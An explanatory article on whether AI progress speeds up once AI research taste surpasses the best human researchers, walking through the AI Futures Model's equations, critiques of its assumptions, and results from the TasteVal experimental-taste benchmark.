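# Will AI progress jump once AI research taste passes the best human researchers? The arguments about the shape of the capability curve

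## What is research taste, and what would it mean to pass the best human researchers?

Research taste is skill at choosing research problems, designing experiments and interpreting their results. It is especially important in artificial intelligence (AI) because AI systems now help with the research that produces their successors. So far they have helped most with programming. Some forecasters expect progress to speed up sharply once AI systems also have better research taste than the best human researchers. Others expect the existing trend to continue or level off.

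### The research cycle

AI companies train language models, the kind of system behind chatbots, by having them predict the next word in an enormous body of text and adjusting billions of internal numbers to reduce the errors. Researchers look for changes that would make the model more capable, such as cleaner data or a different internal design. They can seldom tell from theory which changes will help, so they run experiments.

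AI researchers work in a cycle in which they pick a problem, design an experiment, write the code, run it on specialised chips, interpret the result and choose what to try next. Owen (2024), in *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (research and development), asked eight researchers how they work, and their accounts fit this cycle. They spent little time on hypotheses and planning compared with coding and debugging, which remained a core part of the job even for senior people. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, divides the cycle into six categories and more than sixty tasks, some as specific as watching a training run for faults. It tries to divide the tasks that need taste more finely, such as deciding whether to scale up a new training recipe, because people disagree about them.

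Computing power, or compute, is scarce at every stage of the research cycle. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) describes a typical month at a leading company. Most of the company's compute goes into one large training run, and teams share the rest, called experiment compute. Each team does about one small training run a week and debugs its code on even smaller runs in between. Ideas that work at one scale are tested at the next, and the best are used in the large run. While one team writes code, another team's experiment uses the chips. The five company researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) thought that experiment compute would probably remain a bottleneck even if AI supplied abundant intellectual labour. If so, the pace of progress depends heavily on which experiments a company chooses to run.

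### Implementation, experimental taste and problem choice

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a benchmark for research judgement, separates two abilities that drive AI research. Implementation is writing the code, debugging it and running the experiment. Research taste is deciding which problems are worth solving, which experiments are worth running, and what to conclude from the results.

Suppose a team wants to make a language model cheaper to run. In the standard design, a mechanism called attention compares each word with every earlier word, which takes a lot of computation for long documents. "Sparse" attention compares each word with only some of the earlier ones. Rewriting the model's code to do this, and getting it to run without errors, is implementation. It can be slow. One of Owen's interviewees had spent at least a month on variants of sparse attention.

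Other decisions in the same project call for experimental taste, the part of research taste that applies once the problem is fixed. The team has to decide how small a model it can test on and still learn something about large ones. It also has to know how much results vary by chance. Two runs of the same recipe end with slightly different error rates because training starts from random numbers. If that spread is 1 percent, a half-percent improvement from sparse attention in a single run could be chance. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest human experimenters measured this spread in their first experiment and later threw out any single-run gain smaller than it. People also typically changed one thing per experiment, so they knew what caused the result.

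Research taste also includes choosing which problem to work on. Perhaps the team would have gained more from better data than from more efficient attention. Even flawless experiments can't fix that mistake, and the team may not discover it for a long time, because nobody runs the project it passed over.

*TastyBench*, an early attempt to measure taste in language models, draws the same distinction, comparing strategic taste to picking a mountain and tactical taste to finding the way up. The researchers Owen interviewed also distinguished high-level planning of research directions from detailed planning of experiments, according to Epoch AI's full report. But Wei, in *Practicing AI research*, uses "research taste" for the choice of topics and treats experiment design as a separate skill. A claim that AI has matched human taste can therefore mean quite different things.

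AI systems may master implementation before taste. Kokotajlo and Lifland point out that code is plentiful as training material and easier to check than the choice of an experiment. When they wrote this in April 2025, AI systems helped much more with coding than with choosing experiments.

### Effective compute, uplift and the milestones

A developer can improve a model by using more compute or by using compute more efficiently. Effective compute combines the two by multiplying training compute by software efficiency. If a new method reaches the same ability with half the computation, software efficiency has doubled, and a company using that method on the same chips has doubled its effective compute.

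The phrase "the same ability" is problematic because it assumes there is some way to measure ability. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that simulates the automation of AI research in its AI Futures Model, acknowledged this problem in its August 2026 update. It also said that treating training compute as a single number that determines ability seems increasingly doubtful. Its website now defaults to showing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks.

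AI R&D uplift instead measures how much faster AI software research goes with AI help than without it. Kokotajlo and Lifland, who at first called it the "AI R&D progress multiplier", define it by comparing two hypothetical copies of the leading AI project. One uses AI in its research as normal, the other is forbidden to, and neither can scale up its compute significantly. If the copy without AI needs five weeks to make the progress that the other makes in one, the uplift is 5. Uplift covers the whole research process, so an AI that makes coding five times faster gives an uplift of less than 5, because experiments still take time to run and people still take time to think.

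The AI Futures Project uses these quantities to forecast a series of milestones, and it defines the early ones by asking what an AI company would be willing to give up:

- **Automated Coder (AC).** The leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- **Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR).** The AI matches the top human researcher in research taste and can do all AI research without people. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, describe it as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI.
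- **Artificial superintelligence (ASI).** The AI is much better than the best human at every cognitive task, well beyond AI research.

Kokotajlo and Lifland give a rough measure of "much better": superintelligence is above the best human professional by twice the gap between the median professional and the best. For AI research alone, they measure the gap as a ratio, so doubling the gap means squaring the ratio. If the best researcher's labour were worth four times the median researcher's, a superintelligent AI researcher's labour would be worth sixteen times the best human's.

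In 2025 Kokotajlo and Lifland required a superhuman researcher to match the best human while working thirty times faster and in thirty times the numbers. The newer definition, which compares workforces, sets no minimum speed or number. A company choosing between workforces would weigh speed, cost and numbers along with judgement, so it might choose a very large and fast AI workforce even if its taste were slightly below the best human's.

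### Why the best human is the marker

Until AI passes the best human researchers, a company is better off leaving important decisions to its strongest people. AI can write their code, search the literature and suggest options. But the quality of the research is still limited by those people's choices, and its speed by how fast they can absorb results and decide. Kokotajlo and Lifland picture this arrangement once coding is automated, with elite human scientists directing large teams of AI agents that rapidly carry out their research vision.

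The case for treating the best human as a threshold, and not just another point on a scale, is that once AI has better judgement, a person who overrules it will on average make the decision worse. The company can then stop involving people in these decisions without losing quality, and it no longer has to wait for them. Any further improvement in the AI's taste directly improves the choice of the next experiment.

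The threshold is blurred in practice. AI help speeds up research before any AI reaches it, and Epoch AI notes that an "intelligence explosion" could, on some definitions, begin well before full automation. There is also no single best human researcher, because top researchers have different specialities, so Kokotajlo and Lifland require enough breadth to match several of them. AI may pass people in experimental taste while still trailing in problem choice, in which case people would keep setting the agenda and leave the rest to AI. The SAR comparison is between AI working alone and people working alone. A mixed team could still beat both for a while, which would give a company reason to keep its researchers after the milestone.

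### Good's argument

The idea that AI might take over its own improvement is older than the AI industry. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British statistician I. J. Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses even the cleverest person in all intellectual activities. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, which could design better ones again. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it.

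Good also expected that, before that point, the best intellectual work would come from people and machines in close partnership, with the machine faster and more accurate at routine calculation and the person superior in imagination. Good did not think this division would stay fixed. Good observed that chess ideas that demand imagination from an amateur are routine for a master, so a large part of imagination can be reduced to routine. It is likewise an open question how much of research taste is a set of habits that a machine can learn.

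Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, quotes Good's passage at the start of *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* and notes that many people have since questioned it. Good's argument does not establish how fast machines would improve. Even if each machine can design a better one, each generation might be only slightly better than the last and take longer to build. The modern debate about research taste is largely an attempt to estimate the speed of improvement.

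### Three meanings of "sudden"

People who expect a sudden change when AI passes the best human researchers may mean a change in how able AI systems are, in how fast that ability grows, or in whether that growth is speeding up.

One claim is that AI ability will jump well above its earlier trend, which is called a discontinuity. For example, a measure of ability that had doubled every year might rise tenfold within a few weeks. This would still be a discontinuity if growth returned to its old pace the next month.

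A weaker claim is that the curve will steepen but stay continuous. The doubling time might fall from twelve months to four and stay there. Progress would feel very fast, but without a leap, and anyone who knew the new rate could predict the next year fairly well. A one-off rise in AI R&D uplift could have roughly this effect, at least until new ideas became harder to find.

The claim closest to Good's is that the doubling time will keep shrinking because each improvement in AI brings the next one sooner. Even if no single improvement were large, a forecast based on last year's rate would always be too low.

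These possibilities correspond to different shapes of curve. In exponential growth, a quantity doubles at equal intervals, like savings at a fixed interest rate. In super-exponential growth, each doubling takes less time than the last. An S-curve, such as the logistic curve, starts out almost exponentially, grows fastest in absolute terms at its inflection point, and then levels off at a ceiling. The invented figures below show how many months each successive doubling takes.

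| Shape | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Super-exponential, each doubling a quarter shorter | 12 | 9 | 6.8 | 5.1 | 3.8 |
| S-curve with a ceiling at 20 times the start | 13 | 14 | 17 | 31 | never |

In the super-exponential row, the total time never exceeds 48 months, however many doublings are added, so under the formula the quantity becomes infinite after four years. Growth of this kind is called singular. Nothing real becomes infinite, so some limit that the formula leaves out must take over before then. Super-exponential growth is not always singular, however. If the doublings took 12, 6, 4 and 3 months, and so on (12 divided by 1, 2, 3 and 4), they would keep getting quicker, but the total time would increase without bound, so the quantity would still be finite at every date.

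A single curve can also combine several of these shapes. Ability could grow super-exponentially for two years and then level off at a ceiling, so evidence of a ceiling does not by itself rule out an explosion before ability reaches it.

People can also disagree about the shape of the same progress only because they measure it differently. The AI Futures Project assumes that every tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same number of ECI points. On that assumption, the steady 15 points a year that it estimated in August 2026 is linear growth in ECI but exponential growth in effective compute.

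## How would better taste speed up AI research?

Turning Good's argument into a forecast requires estimating how much better each generation of AI is at research and how much harder the remaining problems are. The AI Futures Model, which the AI Futures Project released in December 2025 and revised in 2026, is the fullest attempt at this that centres on research taste.

The model is a set of equations describing a leading AI company. The company uses coders and chips to run experiments, and taste determines how much it learns from each one. It uses what it learns to improve its software, which gives the next AI system better taste. The forecasters assign a range to each uncertain quantity and run the model many times with values drawn from those ranges, so they report many results as percentages of runs.

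### From coders and chips to experiments

The model divides coding into many small tasks and assumes that AI can do a growing share of them as effective compute rises. People and AI systems divide the work in the most productive way. The tasks are poor substitutes for one another, so a company that writes code instantly but debugs slowly still has to wait for the debugging.

Adding coders also brings diminishing returns, because some work has to happen in sequence. The model takes roughly the square root of total coding labour, so a hundred times as many coders are worth about as much as the original team working ten times faster.

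Code is useless without chips to run it on. The model combines the two into experiment throughput, X, which is roughly the rate at which the company gets experiments done:

X = [α·C^ρ + (1 − α)·L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

L is coding labour after the square-root adjustment. C is experiment compute, raised to the power 0.65 because extra chips also bring diminishing returns. The weight α sets the relative importance of L and C.

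The exponent ρ, called the substitution parameter, determines how well one input can replace the other. If ρ is 1, the inputs are interchangeable and the formula is a weighted sum. If ρ is a very large negative number, the scarcer input limits throughput and adding more of the other achieves almost nothing. If ρ is 0, the formula becomes a Cobb–Douglas function, in which multiplying a given input by ten multiplies throughput by a fixed factor, however unbalanced the inputs are.

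The project's median estimate of ρ is about −0.155. That is close to zero, but any negative value puts a ceiling on what coders can achieve with a fixed supply of chips. Suppose the ceiling is twenty times today's throughput, near the middle of the project's very wide range of 2 to 201. Then a hundred times as many coders would only slightly more than double throughput, while ten times as much experiment compute would raise it about 2.5-fold.

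Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, which tests AI systems, set ρ to zero in a simpler model. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Kwa describes asking Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the AI Futures Model, why that model did not do the same. Lifland answered that with ρ at zero, infinite compute would produce infinite progress even if the workforce never grew, which seemed implausible. This troubled Kwa less, since a company with infinite compute might reach superintelligence in days or weeks. In any case, Kwa expects the ratio of labour to compute to change only 10- to 100-fold over the relevant period, too little for the choice of ρ to affect the results much. The dispute over whether compute would hold back an automated laboratory extends well beyond this parameter.

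### What taste adds

The model multiplies experiment throughput by research taste, T, to get research effort:

research effort = T × X

Research effort is throughput multiplied by taste, so improving taste doesn't bring the diminishing returns that come from adding chips or coders. Doubling taste doubles research effort even if the company adds neither, because it learns as much from one week of experiments as it used to learn from two. Once AI has automated coding, further increases in coding speed help less and less, because the company is short of compute to run the experiments. The AI Futures Project therefore expects taste to be the main driver of any software intelligence explosion.

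The model sets the median human researcher's taste at 1 and assumes that each standard deviation above the median multiplies taste by the same factor. (A standard deviation is a measure of spread; about one person in six is more than one standard deviation above the average.) A researcher at the 99.9th percentile, the best in a thousand, is 3.1 standard deviations above the median. The model sets this researcher's taste at 3.7, so each standard deviation multiplies taste by about 1.5.

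If a company of median researchers replaced them all with people as good as the best in a thousand, the same number of experiments would yield 3.7 times as much research effort. This ratio comes from opinion, and Jaffe and Sherburn point out that until recently forecasters relied on expert judgement for all such taste parameters. The AI Futures Project surveyed twelve people about how the best researchers compare with those at the median and the 90th percentile, but it warns against putting much weight on their answers.

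The model places AI systems on the same scale as human researchers. Every tenfold increase in effective compute raises an AI system's taste by a fixed number of standard deviations, about 1.4 on Lifland's median estimates from December 2025. Once an AI system has better taste than a researcher, the laboratory uses the AI's judgement in place of that person's. The laboratory's overall taste is the average across all researchers after these replacements.

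The table works out what these assumptions imply, leaving aside any upper limit on taste.

| AI taste, in standard deviations above the median researcher | AI taste, relative to the median researcher | Laboratory's average taste, relative to people alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (median researcher) | 1 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| 3.1 (best in a thousand) | 3.7 | 3.4 |
| 9.3 | 51 | 46 |

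An AI system with the median researcher's taste raises average taste by only about 12 percent, because it improves on the judgement of only the weaker half of the staff. With Daniel Kokotajlo's December 2025 settings, AI reaches this level at about the time it makes coding ten times faster. As AI improves further, it replaces more people's judgement, and average taste in the model rises almost in step with it, without a jump when AI passes the best human.

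### How the loop closes

Research effort improves software efficiency, S. The model uses a standard equation from the economics of growth:

rate of improvement in S = S^(1 − β) × research effort

If β were zero, a constant research effort would improve software by the same percentage every year. A positive β means ideas become harder to find. At Lifland's median value of about 0.3, each doubling of software efficiency cuts the percentage growth from a given effort by about a fifth.

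Better software raises effective compute, which improves the taste of the next AI system. In the model, m is the number of times taste doubles for each doubling of effective compute. Lifland's median estimate of m is about 0.25, which means effective compute has to double four times, a sixteenfold increase, for taste to double once.

The loop accelerates only if taste improves quickly enough to make up for ideas becoming harder to find. To isolate the effect of taste, the project imagines a company in which AI has fully automated research, then holds chips and coding ability fixed. If each doubling of AI R&D uplift still comes faster than the last, it calls the result a taste-only singularity.

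Under Lifland's median values, research effort grows almost as fast as further improvements get harder. With chips and coding fixed, uplift doubles whenever taste does. By the time taste has doubled, software is about sixteen times as efficient, and the same percentage improvement takes about 2.4 times as much research effort as before. The company can put in only twice as much effort, so the next doubling of taste takes 2.4 ÷ 2, or about 1.2, times as long.

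The project calls this ratio of successive doubling times b. In general,

b = 2^(β/m − 1)

so b is below 1, and the doublings get faster, whenever m is larger than β.

Modest differences in b add up quickly. Suppose the first doubling takes six months.

| b | Time for the tenth doubling | Time for all ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | about a week | about 19 months |
| 1.0 | 6 months | 5 years |
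| 1.2 | about 31 months | about 13 years |

Ten doublings multiply uplift by about a thousand. At b = 0.7, all later doublings together would take less than another month, so uplift would become infinite in a finite time. The formula does not allow b to fall below 0.5, and at 0.5 the whole infinite series of doublings would take a year. This calculation leaves out the limits of intelligence, but the full model includes them, so its simulated explosions eventually level off.

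### Why the newer model is slower than AI 2027

The AI Futures Project had earlier forecast a much faster acceleration. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence in about a year. Kokotajlo and Lifland explained the pace in the accompanying takeoff forecast. They estimated how long people would need to get from each milestone to the next without help from AI or more training compute, and then how much AI would speed up the work.

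| Milestone | Speed-up of AI research | Median time for people alone to reach the next milestone |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 4 years, unless the first such system is already a superhuman researcher (15% chance) |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 19 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 95 years |
| Artificial superintelligence | 2,000 | – |

Going from a superhuman AI researcher to a superintelligent one would take nineteen years of human research, or about nine months at a constant speed-up of 25. Kokotajlo and Lifland's median forecast for this step was shorter, about four months, because the speed-up rises towards 250 along the way.

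The first two speed-ups show how much they expected taste to help. They assumed that a superhuman coder would make coding about a hundred times faster but research only five times faster. An AI that could also think as well as the best researcher would make research 25 times faster. They based that figure mostly on surveys that asked AI researchers about hypothetical scenarios.

The scenario was only partly based on this calculation. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland said the takeoff forecast influenced the spacing of the milestones but otherwise mainly set out the team's reasoning. Making the takeoff twice as fast or twice as slow would have required a lot of rewriting.

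In the AI 2027 takeoff model, each doubling of uplift took roughly 0.7 times as long as the last (this ratio, b, was between about 0.64 and 0.78). In the December 2025 model, with Lifland's estimates, the median b was about 1.2. A taste-only singularity requires a b below 1, which occurred in 38 percent of runs, and 17 percent had a b below 0.7.

The authors changed their minds mainly because they estimated b differently. The AI 2027 model inferred the rate of diminishing returns from a single guess about how long people alone would need to get from a superhuman coder to a superhuman researcher. The new model calculates b from the gap between top and median researchers, the speed at which AI taste improves, and the rate at which ideas become harder to find. The old model already included an estimate of the gap between researchers, and the new one still uses a fairly optimistic estimate of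 how quickly ideas become harder to find. By elimination, the authors attribute most of the difference to the speed at which AI taste improves. They based their new estimate of that speed on how quickly AI had crossed the range of human ability at other tasks.

A value of b above 1 does not rule out a fast takeoff, because in the full simulation the company can also acquire more chips and keep improving its coding. With Lifland's estimates, 26 percent of runs went from an Automated Coder to superintelligence within a year, and 43 percent within three years. Lifland's own forecasts were higher, at 30 and 60 percent. The model leaves out AI's help with designing and making chips, AI's effects on the wider economy, and the possibility that a company with abundant AI labour would switch to research that needs less compute. So one can doubt that taste alone would cause an explosion and still expect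 superintelligence within a few years of automated coding.

### Can taste be fifty times better?

The model extrapolates beyond human ability. A superintelligent AI researcher is, by definition, twice as far above the best human as the best human is above the median. The best human is about three standard deviations above the median, so the superintelligent researcher is about nine above it. If every three standard deviations multiply taste by 3.7, its experiments are worth about 50 times (3.7³) as much as the median researcher's.

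Kwa questioned whether anyone can know this. Nobody has met a researcher nine standard deviations above the median, a level that fewer than one person in a billion billion would reach in a normal distribution. Perhaps a laboratory could learn fifty times as much from other experiments as from the ones it now runs, or perhaps the best researchers already choose experiments nearly as well as anyone could before seeing the results.

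In the project's survey, one standard deviation of taste was worth about the same between the 90th percentile and the top as between the median and the top. The ratio of the two values was 1.01 if the top researcher was the best of a thousand and 0.95 if the best of a hundred, where 1 means they are equal. The project's model also includes an upper limit on taste, so gains fall increasingly short of what simple multiplication would give.

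The survey supports the scale only within the range of human taste, and even there it rests on twelve opinions. This limitation affects estimates of how far an explosion would go more than whether one would start. The value of b near the human level depends on how taste improves around that level, while the fiftyfold figure describes a point far above it. On Lifland's median values, an AI system with the best human's taste would need roughly 40,000 times as much effective compute to reach that point.

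### Is a laboratory's taste the average of its researchers'?

Kwa also objected to the averaging. If the best 0.3 percent of researchers have 3.7 times the median taste, they contribute only about 1 percent of the lab's total in the model. In practice their influence may be much larger, because they set research directions for everyone else.

The project team agreed that they could replace the average with something better and had planned to, but ran out of time. A more realistic version would have to track how much compute each person and AI system controls, which would make the model much more complicated.

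The choice affects how suddenly AI would speed up research. If a few leaders' decisions matter most, an AI system with the median researcher's taste is worth less than the average suggests, and more of the benefit comes when AI can match the leaders. Progress would then speed up more sharply around the level of the best human. But one acknowledged limitation is that the project does not model how human and AI taste might complement each other. If people and AI systems catch different mistakes, a mixed team could gain from AI taste well before AI matches the leaders, which would make the speedup more gradual.

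### Does taste need experience?

In the model, an AI system's taste depends only on the effective compute used to train it. Taste improves as effective compute increases, regardless of how many experiments the system has seen.

One critic of the model argued that taste is instead a collection of rules of thumb about which experiments will be informative. Researchers learn these rules by running experiments, or from people who have. An AI system can get a one-time head start by reading every textbook and interviewing every expert. The rules also go out of date. A researcher who knows what works in small models may have poor instincts about models a thousand times larger.

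If this is right, taste is harder to separate from experiment throughput than the equations suggest. A company short of compute would run fewer experiments, so its AI systems would have less experience from which to develop taste. The shortage would therefore slow the improvement in taste that was supposed to make up for it. How much this matters depends on how well taste carries over to new problems and how much an AI system can learn from each experiment.

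On the other hand, Kwa suggested that a superhuman researcher might find ways to run each experiment with less compute, or coordinate large numbers of AI coders better than people coordinate one another. The throughput formula relies on estimates of what human researchers would do with more compute or labour, so it may not hold for such a workforce. The project agreed that the model would ideally treat human and AI teams differently here.

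### How much depends on guesses?

The AI Futures Project acknowledges that data support only some of the model's values and that the rest are intuitive guesses. METR counts 33 parameters and warns that such a detailed model can be more sensitive to its assumptions and harder to understand. Kwa found that the time from an Automated Coder to superintelligence was especially sensitive to how quickly AI research taste improves.

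Lifland's median case is close to the threshold for a taste-only singularity. If taste improved about 27 percent faster with effective compute, b would fall from 1.2 to 1. Raising the ratio between the top and median researcher from 3.7 to about 5.3 would have the same effect, because each standard deviation of taste would then bring a larger gain. A survey of twelve people can hardly distinguish between those two ratios, so the 38 percent figure is better read as a measure of the forecasters' uncertainty than as an estimate from data.

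Jaffe and Sherburn showed how much a different value can change the result. On their benchmark of experimental taste, the best AI systems' scores had recently doubled with every 4.6 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, compared with about 8 points in Kokotajlo's August 2026 settings. Substituting the faster rate raised the share of runs with a taste-only singularity from 51 to 88 percent and moved the median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028. The 51 percent comes from Kokotajlo's estimates, so it is not an update of Lifland's 38 percent. Jaffe and Sherburn call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes that the recent trend continues and that problem choice, which they did not measure, improves just as fast.

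The start date of the acceleration is also uncertain. The original model estimated when the Automated Coder would arrive by extrapolating the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take a person. METR found that changing one assumption, about whether this trend speeds up, could move the date from 2028 to 2049. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two methods, one based on how much AI speeds up coding and one on AI companies' revenue. All three methods gave similar dates.

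In the same update, Lifland and colleagues began simulating training runs, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely. In the original equations, a better method improved AI taste immediately, but a company has to train a new AI system before it benefits from the method. At b = 0.7, for example, the tenth doubling in the table above takes a week, which is possible only if the company can also train and start using a better system in that time.

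Kwa's simpler model gives taste no separate role but still forecasts a large acceleration. It has eight parameters and assumes that AI does an ever larger share of research work but never quite all of it. People concentrate on what is left, so when AI can do 99 percent of the work, human labour is a hundred times as productive. The median forecast for reaching this point is 2032, and in most runs research output is 300 to 3,000 times higher by 2035. Software efficiency grows enormously in these runs, but more slowly than an exponential. By design, the model cannot produce super-exponential growth unless its inputs, such as compute, also grow super-exponentially. Kwa therefore uses it to forecast when AI will automate research, not what happens afterwards, when superhuman taste could make progress faster than the model predicts.

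## Do AI systems already design experiments better than experts?

The best AI systems now design experiments better than experts on small research problems with a clear score. The main evidence is TasteVal, a benchmark that Jaffe and Sherburn published in October 2026. They gave human experts and twenty language models the same problems, computing budget and programmer. The best model matched the experts' final results with less than half the computing time.

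Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, who build the AI Futures Model, supported the design of TasteVal. The benchmark measures almost exactly what they call taste in their model, which makes its results easy to use in forecasts. But TasteVal fixes the research problem in advance, so it measures experimental taste but not problem choice.

### How TasteVal works

TasteVal has eight tasks from ordinary AI research, such as selecting training data, training small language models and making models resist malicious prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the tasks secret to keep solutions out of models' training data, but they published the instructions for one task they decided not to use. That task starts with about five billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of raw web text in nine languages. The goal is to pick the 500 million tokens that will train the best small language model, with every language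 counting equally towards the score. The pool contains 1.47 billion tokens of Chinese but only 12 million of Zulu, so giving each language an equal share would mean repeating the Zulu text more than four times. Whoever attempts the task has to judge whether this much repetition helps, how strictly to filter out spam and cookie notices, and how to order the text for training.

The person or model making these decisions is called the Researcher. The Researcher describes each experiment in words, and a separate AI system, the Coder, writes the code, runs it and reports the results, so being a good programmer gives a Researcher no advantage. The Coder is always Claude Opus 4.8, a model from the AI company Anthropic, and is not told whether the Researcher is a person or a model. It is not allowed to fill important gaps in a description or suggest what to try next. Other AI systems monitor both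 the Researcher and the Coder for violations.

Each run allows 40 hours of computing on a single H100, a chip widely used to train AI, within a total of 120 hours. Only time when the chip is busy counts towards the 40 hours, so the Researcher can think for a long time between experiments without using them up. Experiments run one at a time. After each one, the Researcher sees a score on one dataset, but the final result comes from a separate dataset that the Researcher never sees.

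The 24 human experts had relevant research experience and had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Jaffe and Sherburn paid them to read the relevant literature for 4 to 16 hours before starting, and did not let them use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline. Each model attempted each task six times, and its result is the average over all its attempts.

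### Measuring speed and final quality

The compute multiplier measures how quickly a Researcher makes progress. If the best expert reaches a certain score after 40 hours of computing and a model reaches it after 20, the model's compute multiplier is 40 ÷ 20 = 2.

If the model's final score is lower than the expert's, the comparison uses the model's final score instead. For example, OpenAI's o1 used its full 40 hours, but the experts matched its final score in about 7 percent of that time, so its compute multiplier is 0.07.

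The performance multiplier compares final scores, regardless of time. It sets a deliberately simple solution at 0 and the expert's final result at 1. A model that finishes halfway between them has a multiplier of 0.5, and one that improves on the simple solution 1.5 times as much as the expert did has a multiplier of 1.5.

Comparing models directly with the experts works badly when the models are far from expert level. Every model that fails to match the expert's first submission on a task gets the same compute multiplier for that task. A model that far exceeds the expert's best score gets credit only for how soon it passed that score. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore compare the oldest models with GPT-4 and the newest with Opus 5.0, then convert the results into human units. The recent trend shows a similar growth rate when every model is compared directly with the experts.

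### Results

The table shows some of the OpenAI models (GPT and o1) and Anthropic models (Opus and Fable) in order of their compute multipliers.

| Researcher | Compute multiplier (95% interval) | Performance multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.03 (0.01–0.08) | 0.22 |
| o1 | 0.07 (0.03–0.14) | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 (0.06–0.21) | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 (0.16–0.54) | 0.70 |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45–1.78) | 1.01 |
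| Best human expert on each task | 1 | 1 |
| Opus 5.0 | 1.29 (0.69–2.33) | 1.11 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 |
| Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 |
| Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 |

Opus 5.5 is the only model in the table that beats the experts by more than the margin of error. The intervals are wide mostly because there are only eight tasks, and a model's multiplier often differs by orders of magnitude between them. The errors largely affect all models in the same direction, so Jaffe and Sherburn are more confident in the trend than in any one model's result.

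Opus 5.5 also cost about one-thirtieth as much as an expert. An average run cost $282, including the chip and all the AI systems involved, compared with $9,123 for a run directed by an expert. This advantage would probably shrink in large experiments, because chips would account for much more of the cost.

The compute multiplier rose about 85-fold between the June 2023 version of GPT-4 and Opus 5.5. Until December 2025 it doubled every 14.0 months. Since then it has doubled every 3.0 months, with a 95 percent interval of 1.7 to 5.0 months.

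To find when the trend changed, Jaffe and Sherburn split it at different models' release dates and fitted a separate exponential to each side. The best split was at the release of GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025. They then generated artificial data sets without a break, and fewer than one in a thousand showed an apparent change as strong as the one in the real data. The exact date is less certain. When they resampled the real data, 48 percent of samples put the break at GPT-5.2, and most of the others put it at a nearby release. Leaving out the two newest models made little difference to the recent growth rate.

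The faster growth began well before AI matched the experts, since GPT-5.2's compute multiplier was only 0.28. Two exponentials, one before December 2025 and one after, fit the data closely, and there was no obvious further jump as models passed the expert baseline. So the curve steepened at the break, but this does not show that each doubling is now quicker than the last.

### Why final scores did not speed up

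The performance multiplier has doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no statistically significant break. Both trends come from the same runs.

This is probably because experiments on a fixed problem bring diminishing returns. In a hypothetical example, an expert scores 0.4 after 5 hours, 0.8 after 10 and 1.0 after 40. A model that scores 0.4 after 40 hours has a compute multiplier of 5 ÷ 40, or about 0.13. If its successor scores 0.8 in the same time, both the score and the compute multiplier double. If a third model then scores 1.0, the score rises by only a quarter, but the compute multiplier quadruples from 0.25 to 1.

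TasteVal's results fit this pattern. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, the performance multiplier roughly tripled and the compute multiplier rose about tenfold. Between GPT-5.2 and Opus 5.5, the performance multiplier rose by about 60 percent, but the compute multiplier still rose eightfold.

Part of the apparent acceleration may therefore come from models reaching the flat part of the experts' curve, where a small improvement saves many hours. Jaffe and Sherburn recalculated the results as if every run had stopped early, when scores were still rising faster. The recent doubling time became longer, as expected under this explanation. But with any budget of 10 hours or more, it stayed within the original margin of error, and Opus 5.5's multiplier stayed between 2.0 and 2.4.

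The compute multiplier matters more than the performance multiplier for forecasting the speed of research. A compute multiplier of 2 means getting the same result in half the time on the same chip, which is also what doubled taste means in the AI Futures Model. The performance multiplier can't be converted into time saved in this way, because a 10 percent better score on a task might represent a day of work or a year.

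Opus 5.5's final scores exceeded the simple solution by a margin only 14 percent larger than the best experts' margin, so on these tasks it mostly reached similar results sooner. It did so by tuning and combining known methods, and Jaffe and Sherburn found no submission with a component that was new to the literature. A laboratory that needs results beyond the reach of today's experts might gain less from such a Researcher than the compute multiplier of 2.3 suggests.

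### What happens without a clear score?

TasteVal's tasks are unusually easy to check. Scoring typically takes under ten minutes and varies little by chance, and the score the Researcher sees predicts the final score well. Researchers at AI companies often have to invent their own measure of progress, and that measure may be misleading.

Jaffe and Sherburn tested the effect of hiding the scoring rule on four tasks. They told the Researcher that its work would be scored, but not how, and removed the data for checking its progress. Opus 5.0's compute multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057.

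Both models responded by building their own tests. Opus 5.0 often looked for public data that resembled what it expected the hidden test to contain. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of its training data for testing, and scores on that data often predicted the final score poorly.

With only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant. The experts' baseline also came from the easier version with visible scores, so the models might compare better with experts whose scores were hidden too. The two models lost similar shares of their multipliers, so there is no sign that progress is slower when the score is hidden, but two models are too few to be sure.

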